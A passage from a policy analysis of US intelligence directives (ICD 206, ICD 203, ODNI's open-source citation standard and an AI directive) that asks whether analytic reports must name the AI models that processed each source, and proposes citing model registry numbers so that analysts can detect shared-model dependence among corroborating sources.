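An agency would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier or an office changed a model. Existing rules provide a useful trigger. The same section of the US Code calls for guidelines on tracking which other systems depend on a model when someone retrains or retires it. The AI directive requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice if it expects a change that could seriously harm another agency's work.

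### Naming the model in the report

Recording which model processed each stream doesn't lower *c*, but it lets analysts see when reports share a model and which ones to re-examine if someone later finds a flaw in it. US rules already require several parts of this record, but none of the main directives requires the report itself to name the model.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) lists what each citation in a finished intelligence product must contain, including the originator, a unique identifier, a title where possible, the date and the classification. The list does not include software that processed the material. ICD 206 also encourages a summary of which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst writing about the quarry could follow every rule and describe the photograph, the call and the posts as corroborating one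 another without knowing that the same model had processed all three.

*Analytic Standards*, or ICD 203, is more open to interpretation. It calls for analysts to identify the "sources and methodologies" behind a judgement and to describe factors such as possible deception. A strict reader could count a vehicle detector or a speech recogniser as a methodology, but the directive never mentions AI. In April 2026, ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives and the AI directive.

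Open-source material has the clearest rule. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public, commercial and open-source information. Federal News Network reported that it explains how to cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including classification models. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that the standard applies to all-source products as well as open-source ones. The model that summarised the local posts should therefore appear in a citation. The standard might also cover a satellite image the agency bought commercially, but not a secret image or an intercepted call.

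The AI directive partly fills the gap. It tells agencies to inform recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This notice shows that a model was involved, but not which one. Separately, the directive provides for a central registry of the intelligence community's AI models and for tracking each model's provenance throughout its life. It asks agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable.

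Nothing links the report to the registry, but each citation could carry the registry number of every model that had processed the material. ODNI could add these numbers without rewriting ICD 206, because the directive allows new standards for kinds of source that don't fit its citation format. A number would reveal less than a product name, and analysts can already leave out citation details that would raise a report's classification.

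The number would help with corroboration only if the registry showed which models are related, since related models in form C can have different names. Each entry should therefore give the original model, its version and the source of the training labels. ODNI's chief AI officer decides what entries contain, and the directive doesn't list these details.

The exceptions could leave gaps in the record. Agencies need not tell recipients about AI when operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it, and those reasons come up often in signals and human intelligence. Most of the directive, including the registry, also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. If an open-source analyst summarised the posts with such a tool, the registry need not contain the model, even if another office had adapted the same model to process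 the intercepted call.
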